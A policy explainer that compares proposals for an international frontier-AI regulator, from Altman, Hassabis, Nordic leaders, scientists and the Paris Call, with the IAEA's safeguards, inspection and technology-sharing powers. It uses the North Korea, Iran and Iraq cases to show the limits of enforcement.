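# The IAEA, a proposed AI regulator and the power to compel sharing of private technology

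## The proposals and the question they raise

Politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies have proposed international bodies to oversee frontier models, the most capable AI models, which only a handful of companies build. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities around the world. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, named the IAEA as one precedent, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards, in a Financial Times article on 1 July 2026. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and analyse the capabilities and risks of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forum also "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

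According to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), another account of the article, countries that accepted the forum's standards would get stable access to the most advanced models. The Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026) that companies in those countries would need regular certification to keep their access. The forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman also wanted it to "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", to keep commercial pressure from driving them into an unsafe race.

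The forum would own no models, so somebody would have to supply them. Altman could presumably commit OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Google DeepMind, his main American rivals, or a Chinese developer. The reports on his article identify no supplier and do not cover what a member would pay, whether it would get the newest model or last year's, whether the supplier could cut it off in a dispute, or what would happen if a developer refused. Even a willing developer may not be free to supply its models. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, as Newsday reported from the G7 summit in France.

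Altman's proposal does not include a power of compulsion. The only penalty in the reported scheme falls on customers, who lose access if they break the rules. By these accounts, a developer that ignored the forum would face no penalty. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question because inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where labs train their models. Better visibility would help catch a lab that breaks a safety rule, but it would do little to settle whether a lab has to serve a country it would rather not serve.

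The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an intergovernmental organisation with about 180 member states. It is linked to the United Nations but has its own statute and governing bodies. Under its statute, it promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology in power stations, medicine and farming. It also runs safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. SiliconANGLE describes the agency's purpose as policing civilian nuclear energy, which leaves out promotion, the part of its work closest to Altman's offer of technology to countries that keep the rules. States accept safeguards by agreement, and the agency cannot order a company or a state to share technology, so its example cannot justify giving an AI regulator that power.

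### What "sharing" and "compelling" mean

The word "share" causes much of the confusion. In the same month as Altman's article, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that labs should "voluntarily share models" with a standards body before release, in a text that TechCentral quotes. Hassabis meant sharing with testers, while Altman meant sharing with countries and companies that want to use the models. People who want the technology itself could use the same word.

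*Evaluator access* gives an inspector or tester access to a model to judge its risks. It can end when the test ends, and it includes no right to use the model for anything else.

*User access* is permission to use a model that stays on servers its developer controls. It usually runs through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI's paying customers have user access now. The developer sees the traffic, can refuse particular requests, and can close the account.

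*Technology transfer* means handing over the weights, the code or the know-how so that the recipient can run or rebuild the system. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. According to TechCentral, no authority can recall or pause a model once its developer has published the weights. The same would largely apply to weights given to a foreign government, since the developer would have no technical means of getting every copy back.

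A developer might welcome evaluator access, sell user access and fight technology transfer in court, so each needs its own argument.

"Compel" also needs a narrow definition. A regulator compels a developer when it imposes a duty, backed by a sanction, that the developer cannot avoid by declining to take part. Fining a developer for turning away an inspector whom the law entitles to enter is compulsion, but taking away its seat in a forum it never had to join is not. A rule that a model must pass a test before anyone may sell it in a given country is harder to classify. If the United States had such a rule, a Chinese firm with few American customers could escape it by staying out of the market. A firm in San Francisco realistically could not, so the rule would seem to compel only the San Francisco firm.

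Sanctions are also the issue on which outside critics have pressed the companies hardest. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings Institution fellow and former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has drawn a comparison with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee of bank supervisors. TechCentral reports that he thinks both succeeded because breaking their rules had consequences. Where compliance is voluntary, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Neither body fines banks itself. Governments and national supervisors turn the two bodies' standards into rules for banks, so an international body can have a great deal of influence without imposing sanctions itself.

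### What the proposers ask for

OpenAI's interest in the IAEA goes back to May 2023, when Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the post *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. They suggested that companies begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily and that individual countries follow. The authority's powers were all meant to check and restrain developers, and the plan did not require developers to supply anyone with a model.

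Altman made the comparison again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances change. He did not say what powers it would have. At the G7 summit in June, he asked for an "international forum" in which countries would draw up the guardrails and, according to Newsday, said that the task should not be left to technology companies alone. The Financial Times article followed two weeks later and added the offer of access.

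Since then OpenAI has published more on standards than on access. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September 2026, proposes a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, again led by the United States. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release review or approval requirements. That wording leaves governments free to add such requirements, but the proposal still falls far short of the inspecting authority proposed in 2023.

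OpenAI does accept legal duties in some areas. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment, and to require developers to secure the systems they control. Another OpenAI post, of 30 November, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and for developers to have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. An AI-assisted summary of that post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the first threshold, and that an agreement would still need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

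Hassabis's plan is more concrete about procedure than the other company proposals. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers under government oversight and is funded by industry fees. The US government would back the new body, the labs would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. It would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had been shown to work, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

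The second stage would be compulsory for any developer that depends on American customers, but it would require them only to give evaluators access to their models. Hassabis does not explain how a body anchored in the US would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. South Africa's TechCentral objects that the framework does not guarantee countries that build no frontier models any access to them, or a say in the body that decides. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, would go further than Hassabis on enforcement. He has argued for a US federal agency with statutory power to block the release of unsafe models, along the lines of the country's aviation regulator.

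The most prominent proposal from governments is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison does not appear in the text of the call, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. The signatories address three groups:

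- They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
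- They ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The mandatory tests in the first request are part of protocols that the companies themselves are to develop, and the signatories name no authority that would impose them. Press reports often shortened this to a call for mandatory testing, as if the law would require it. Under the second request, all regions would get access only to expertise and evaluation. The leaders say they want to avoid widening the gap between countries "in access to the benefits of AI", but they attach no duty to that aim.

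Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relies on Reuters, the body they want would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. The signatories argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. They also want developers to keep frontier models air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) and under independent oversight at first. This conflicts with Altman's offer, since nobody can reach an air-gapped model through an API. Foreign customers could not use the model until the air gap ended, although evaluators could examine it on the premises.

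The table sorts the proposals by what they would have developers share. "None" means the published text or the reports on it contain no request for developers to share anything.

| Proposal | Evaluator access | User access | Technology transfer | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for an IAEA-like body (2023) | Inspections, audits and compliance tests | None | None | Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power |
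| Altman in New Delhi (February 2026) | Unspecified | None | None | Unspecified |
| Altman's US-led forum (July 2026) | Implied by the forum's analysis of capabilities and risks | Stable access for countries and companies that follow the rules | None | Countries and companies that want access; its hold over developers is unclear |
| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Review up to 30 days before release | None | None | Nobody at first; later, developers that deploy frontier models in the US |
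| Norwegian-Finnish call (September 2026) | "Sufficient access to assess risks" for qualified evaluators | A general aim, with no duty | None | Nobody; an appeal to companies, governments and UN members |
| Scientists' letter (October 2026) | Independent oversight, of unspecified depth | None; the air gap would delay it | None | Organisations that develop or test cyber-capable models, under a regime that governments have yet to design |

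None of the proposals in the table calls for technology transfer. The two with real enforcement power, OpenAI's 2023 proposal and the second stage of Hassabis's, would use it to get models tested or to hold them back. Only Altman's forum includes an offer of user access, which depends on the goodwill of the models' suppliers. A regulator that could compel a developer to provide user access or hand over weights would therefore go beyond every proposal in the table, and considerably beyond the IAEA.

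### The September signatories and the Paris Call

An agreement among governments can bind a developer only if the right governments join. The most important is the developer's home government, meaning the one with legal authority over it, usually in the country where it is based. For most frontier developers that is the United States or China, and neither signed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

The list on the Finnish president's website on 21 September has 22 names: the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries, with Finland appearing twice. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Reports have differed on France. The Finnish list omits it, and Stanciuc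 names it among the absent powers, with the US, China, the UK, Japan and India. France was not an original signatory, but it may have joined since, because the statement remained open for endorsement.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the document is not binding and establishes no UN agency. The document also leaves the thresholds that would trigger a meeting of states for later negotiation. Support for a new regime may be weaker than the list of signatories suggests. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, but in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

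On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments, companies and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Norwegian-Finnish call among the efforts it builds on. That citation may explain some of the confusion about France's signature. The governments at the meeting differed from those on the September list. Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain took part, as did the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

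OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. ABC Color reports that developers undertook to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, set up ways to interrupt a system's operation, and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to work out a common evaluation framework and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository. They will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on reporting serious incidents.

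Some of the main developers have now accepted evaluator access in a text they share with governments, which is more than the September call achieved, but they have not accepted compulsion. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. The reported commitments do not promise other countries user access or technology transfer.

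Further talks are likely, though governments seem to want different things from them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists international governance as one area of that cooperation.

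## What the IAEA can require of states and plant operators

The IAEA can inspect a country's plants only under an agreement with that country. Article III of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, allows it to apply safeguards to projects it supports, to an arrangement between states if the parties ask, and to a single state's nuclear activities if that state asks. IAEA membership alone does not oblige a country to admit inspectors. For most countries, that duty comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Every other country in the treaty agrees to give up nuclear weapons and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

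Article XII of the Statute gives the IAEA powers that apply only to its own projects and to arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards. In those cases, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and the agency can require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. The plutonium rule is probably the closest the Statute comes to a compulsory handover, though it covers material rather than technology. Governments have never put the rule into practice, and talks on an international plutonium store ended without agreement in 1982.

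### The agreement and the operator's books

The IAEA has narrower rights under NPT agreements, which follow the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one of these comprehensive safeguards agreements accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities. The "exclusive purpose" is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives, so inspectors have no right to learn how a plant's equipment works except where that helps them account for the material.

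The state must first send the IAEA a list of its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Mines and ore processing are exempt, and the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The state must also describe each plant's location, capacity and layout, and the route nuclear material takes through it. The IAEA must receive the description of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives there.

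The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where all material that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The operator keeps stock accounts for each zone and operating records, such as calibration data for tanks and instruments, and must retain both for at least five years. The state reports stock changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must report without delay.

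Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 45. The books show 105 tonnes. If the stocktaking finds 104.9, the missing tenth of a tonne is "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because measurements have errors and material sticks to pipes. A gap too large to be measurement error must have another cause.

The IAEA judges how serious a loss is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only the fissile isotope uranium-235, and the amount is 25 kg in uranium enriched to 20% or more and 75 kg in uranium below that level. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it would first need further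 enrichment.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody may have opened a container, and camera images help inspectors check whether anyone moved it. Inspectors can install seals or cameras only where the state has agreed to them in the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed document attached to each safeguards agreement.

### The inspector's visit

The IAEA proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The agency can refer repeated refusals to its 35-country Board of Governors. During a visit, inspectors may examine records, measure nuclear material, test instruments, watch the operator take samples, and receive duplicates of those samples. On routine inspections they can go only to agreed "strategic points". They may not run equipment or give orders to staff. State officials may accompany them as long as this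 does not delay the work.

The notice period depends on the type of visit. The last two rows of the table come from the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state may accept, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| First check of the state's list of material | One week |
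| Check on material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of larger plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and of sealed stores of such material | 24 hours |
| Other routine inspections | One week |
| A random share of routine inspections | None |
| Special inspection | As soon as possible after consulting the state |
| Certain visits to declared nuclear facilities | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |
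| Other locations the IAEA specifies | 24 hours |

The agency can seek a special inspection when it finds a state's information unsatisfactory. The inspection can extend to places outside the routine list, but only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, inspectors have no power to force their way in, but the Board can call on the state to act without delay, and some disputes can go to arbitration.

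The Additional Protocol was a response to Iraq, which had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. The IAEA adopted the model text, INFCIRC/540, in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, at places the state never listed. If the state cannot give access to such a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

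According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 had Additional Protocols. The table breaks down the total. The conclusions come from the agency's statement for 2024, as summarised by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research body.

| Agreement | States | What the IAEA can conclude if it finds no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 138 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; after a longer evaluation, all material did |
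| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants stayed in peaceful use |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful use |

The longer evaluation can take years. By June 2026 the IAEA had reached the wider conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63, according to an EU statement published by the bloc's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The agency could draw no conclusion for 2024 about 14 of the states with only a comprehensive agreement, because they still used an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four countries, apart from the nuclear-armed states, that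 had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

### From a bad finding to the Security Council

Inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. Under the model agreement, the Board can act without proof of a bomb programme if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material. A state can therefore be reported to the Board solely for shutting inspectors out.

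The Board decides by simple majority. If it finds non-compliance, Article XII of the Statute requires it to call on the state to correct the problem and to report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can cut off assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot fine anyone, close a plant or punish an operator.

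Before 2025 the Board had reported six countries to the Security Council. Two cases ended without confrontation, because Romania's new government disclosed its communist predecessor's violations in 1992 and Libya gave up its weapons programme before the Board reported it in 2004. The Council took coercive measures against Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but it did so against North Korea only 13 years after the Board first reported it. It took no action on Syria, which the Board reported in 2011 with Russia and China voting against.

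### Keeping commercial secrets

Plant owners worried about industrial espionage from the start, and the template has several provisions to reassure them. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If the state considers a plant drawing particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises and leave it there. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area, and in principle need not know what happens inside.

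Under paragraph 5 of the template, the IAEA may not pass on what it learns under the agreement to "any State, organization or person". It may share the information with the Board and with staff who need it for their work, and the Board may publish summaries of nuclear material if the states concerned consent. Article VII of the Statute separately forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. An AI regulator that copied these rules could examine a company's technology but would not be allowed to give it to anyone else.

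Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access, which is inspection under arrangements that limit what inspectors can see. The state can ask for it to protect commercially sensitive information, to keep weapons-related know-how from spreading, or for safety or security reasons. Staff might cover a machine, clear papers from a desk or log off computers before the inspectors enter. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If covering a machine prevented that, the state and the agency would have to find another way to provide the assurance.

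In the United States, the government acts as an intermediary between IAEA inspectors and private sites. It must give the owner or operator written notice before an inspection under the protocol can take place, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. Under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Subsidiary arrangements*, a site can also ask for its own managed-access arrangement, which the government then negotiates with the IAEA.

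The Board is probably the weak point in the IAEA's confidentiality. News agencies regularly obtain confidential reports that the IAEA sends to member states, as Reuters and AFP both did with reports on Iran in 2026. The leaked material is mostly stockpile figures, diplomatic correspondence and descriptions of sites. A company would lose far more if the reports contained engineering drawings, which is a good reason to keep such drawings out of the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

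### A centrifuge enrichment plant

These rules are unusually hard to apply at a commercial enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%. The plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, whose fast-turning cylinders, called rotors, slightly separate the lighter uranium-235. Pipes connect large numbers of centrifuges into cascades, so each stage enriches the gas a little further. The rotors' materials and bearings are closely held commercial secrets. They are also a proliferation risk, because a government that learned them could build its own plant to make material for weapons.

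Inspectors have to look inside the cascade hall, where the centrifuges are and where the operator has the most to keep secret. If they only counted cylinders at the gates, the operator could re-pipe the cascades, or feed the product through them again, and make highly enriched uranium from material that never appeared in the plant's records.

The countries that owned the technology negotiated a solution in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ended in 1983. The participants were Australia, Japan, the United States, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany), and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community. They agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access" for plants with a declared maximum enrichment of 5% and a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of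 enrichment effort. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls between 4 and 12 times a year, depending on the plant's size, and the operator had to let them in within two hours of their request. That would give staff time to cover sensitive equipment, but hardly enough to remove illicit pipework.

Inspectors follow an agreed route through the hall and do not open the centrifuges. They compare the visible pipework with the declared design, check seals, and use radiation detectors to estimate the enrichment of the gas in the pipes. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal whether a plant has ever enriched uranium above its declared level. Some later plants are several times larger than the 1983 terms were designed for, and the IAEA has since revised its approach to them.

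The uranium outside the hall matters just as much. A standard product cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium. At 5% enrichment, that includes roughly 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so a single missing cylinder would be serious. The next table shows where information from the plant goes.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Rotor materials, bearings and operating settings | Nobody outside, beyond what the home government requires under its own rules |
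| Layout and flow of material | The state and the IAEA; the most sensitive drawings can stay on the state's premises |
| Weight and enrichment of each batch | The state and the IAEA; in the EU, Euratom as well |
| Camera images and seal checks | The inspectorates |
| Dust samples | The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and approved partner laboratories |
| Unaccounted-for material | The state; the Board if a problem arises |
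| Conclusion on the country as a whole | IAEA members, with a summary for the public |

The inspectors learn what the plant produced but almost nothing that would help a competitor build one. This worked because the agency needs fairly simple information, the amount of uranium and its enrichment level. Abdul Qadeer Khan carried out the best-known theft of centrifuge technology without any involvement from inspectors. He took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s after working for a subcontractor in the Urenco programme.

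### Nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have done so voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses plants from the lists they offer. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA. Worldwide that year, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

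President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open U.S. civilian nuclear plants to inspection on similar terms because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets while American competitors escaped. The offer excluded activities of direct national security significance. The U.S. Additional Protocol keeps that exclusion, as the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains, and the United States decides for itself what the exclusion covers. A U.S. Senate committee report noted that the country was "under no obligation" to accept the protocol.

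An AI agreement with the same exclusion would let the US government remove a model from inspection by classing it as a security matter. The government already worries about the military and cyber uses of frontier models, so the exclusion could cover many of them.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea shows how a determined state can resist a system that depends on consent. Its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

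The crisis returned a decade later, when North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its exit from the NPT the following month. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under the template, the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so leaving the treaty ends the IAEA's right to inspect. Some governments dispute that the withdrawal was valid, but the inspectors have not returned permanently. The Board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council adopted no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

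### Iran since June 2025

Iran has closed its main plants to inspectors without leaving the NPT. Its safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, a year later. This looks like a mix-up with a second resolution, which told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, distinguishes the two.

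Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to the director general's statement in IAEA (2025). In a letter of 2 February 2026, quoted in IAEA (2026), Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of further attack. War broke out again on 28 February, and the agency then stopped verification in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), which cited the agency's June report. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances, as reported in Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

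The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the 2025 attacks. About 42 kg at that level contains a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it does not know how much of the rest survived.

The Board waited more than a year after its finding to refer the case. It postponed the referral three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before approving it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes this as the only visit since the June 2025 strikes,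 which seems inconsistent with the inspections reported in November 2025.

By mid-November the inspectors had seen no other Iranian facility since the referral. In a report of 13 November, quoted by AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material". It asked Iran for gradual steps towards inspections. According to the JNS account, Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained. Iran's objection has some substance, because there is no agreed procedure for inspecting a plant that another IAEA member has just bombed, but the lack of inspections hinders verification whether or not the objection is justified.

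### Iraq in 1991 and the veto

The Security Council can require much more of a state than the IAEA can. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. The terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons-related material and equipment, accept inspections anywhere, and let the IAEA remove or destroy what it found.

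Iraq's first declarations left out most of the programme. In June, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site. The Council responded on 15 August with Resolution 707, which demanded "full, final, and complete disclosure" of Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. Iraq had to give inspectors immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment, record or vehicle. It also had to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

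Unlike states under ordinary safeguards, Iraq had no say over the strategic points and no right to withhold commercial secrets. It still resisted, and in September its forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents they had found. The pressure on Iraq to comply came from a trade embargo and the threat of renewed war, neither of which the IAEA could have supplied.

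The inspectors used even this disclosure to find and dismantle the programme, not to share technology with others. When Iraq handed over a new declaration of about 12,000 pages in 2002, the five permanent members of the Council received the full text, while the ten elected members got a copy without the passages that might help somebody build a weapon.

The UN Security Council could bind Iraq because no permanent member objected. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States). A permanent member can block an enforcement demand directed at itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement.

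A Security Council veto can also protect a friendly state, as it did with Iran. After the Board's first referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. Western governments hold that they came back into force in 2025, while Russia and China say that their legal basis expired in October of that year. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the new referral, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2 with two abstentions. The Council still met on the referral on 27 October, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia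 rejects legality of nuclear* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, although Russia rejected the meeting's legality.

The United States and China, home to most frontier AI developers, can both veto Security Council resolutions. A resolution modelled on 707 could in theory order a smaller country to open its AI laboratories, but it could not do the same to OpenAI or a leading Chinese developer unless Washington or Beijing allowed it. The General Assembly can debate a veto but cannot overturn it. It discussed the veto on the Iran panel on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

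## How nuclear technology is shared

The IAEA's other job is to help countries obtain nuclear technology for peaceful use. For its many members without a nuclear power plant, this is often the more visible part of its work. Any precedent for making AI developers share their technology would most likely be here, but members decide for themselves what to supply, and most of the binding duties fall on the countries that ask for help.

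### Offers and duties in the Statute

The table shows who may or must act under the supply articles of the IAEA Statute.

| Article | Subject | Who acts | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIII.A | Information in general | Any member | "Should" provide what it judges helpful |
| VIII.B | Scientific information developed with IAEA assistance | The member that received the assistance | "Shall" give the agency all of it |
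| IX.A | Enriched uranium, plutonium and similar material | Any member | "May" offer as much as it thinks advisable, on agreed terms |
| IX.D | Material a member has already offered | The member that offered it | "Shall" deliver it on request |
| X | Services, equipment and facilities | Any member | "May" offer them |
| XI.F | Projects set up with IAEA help | The member that asked for help | Must promise no military use and accept safeguards |
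| XII.A | The same projects | The member that asked for help | Must keep records, send progress reports and follow the agency's safety rules |

None of these articles requires a member to supply a reactor, a design or know-how. A government could share no information and say that, in its judgement, none of its information would be helpful.

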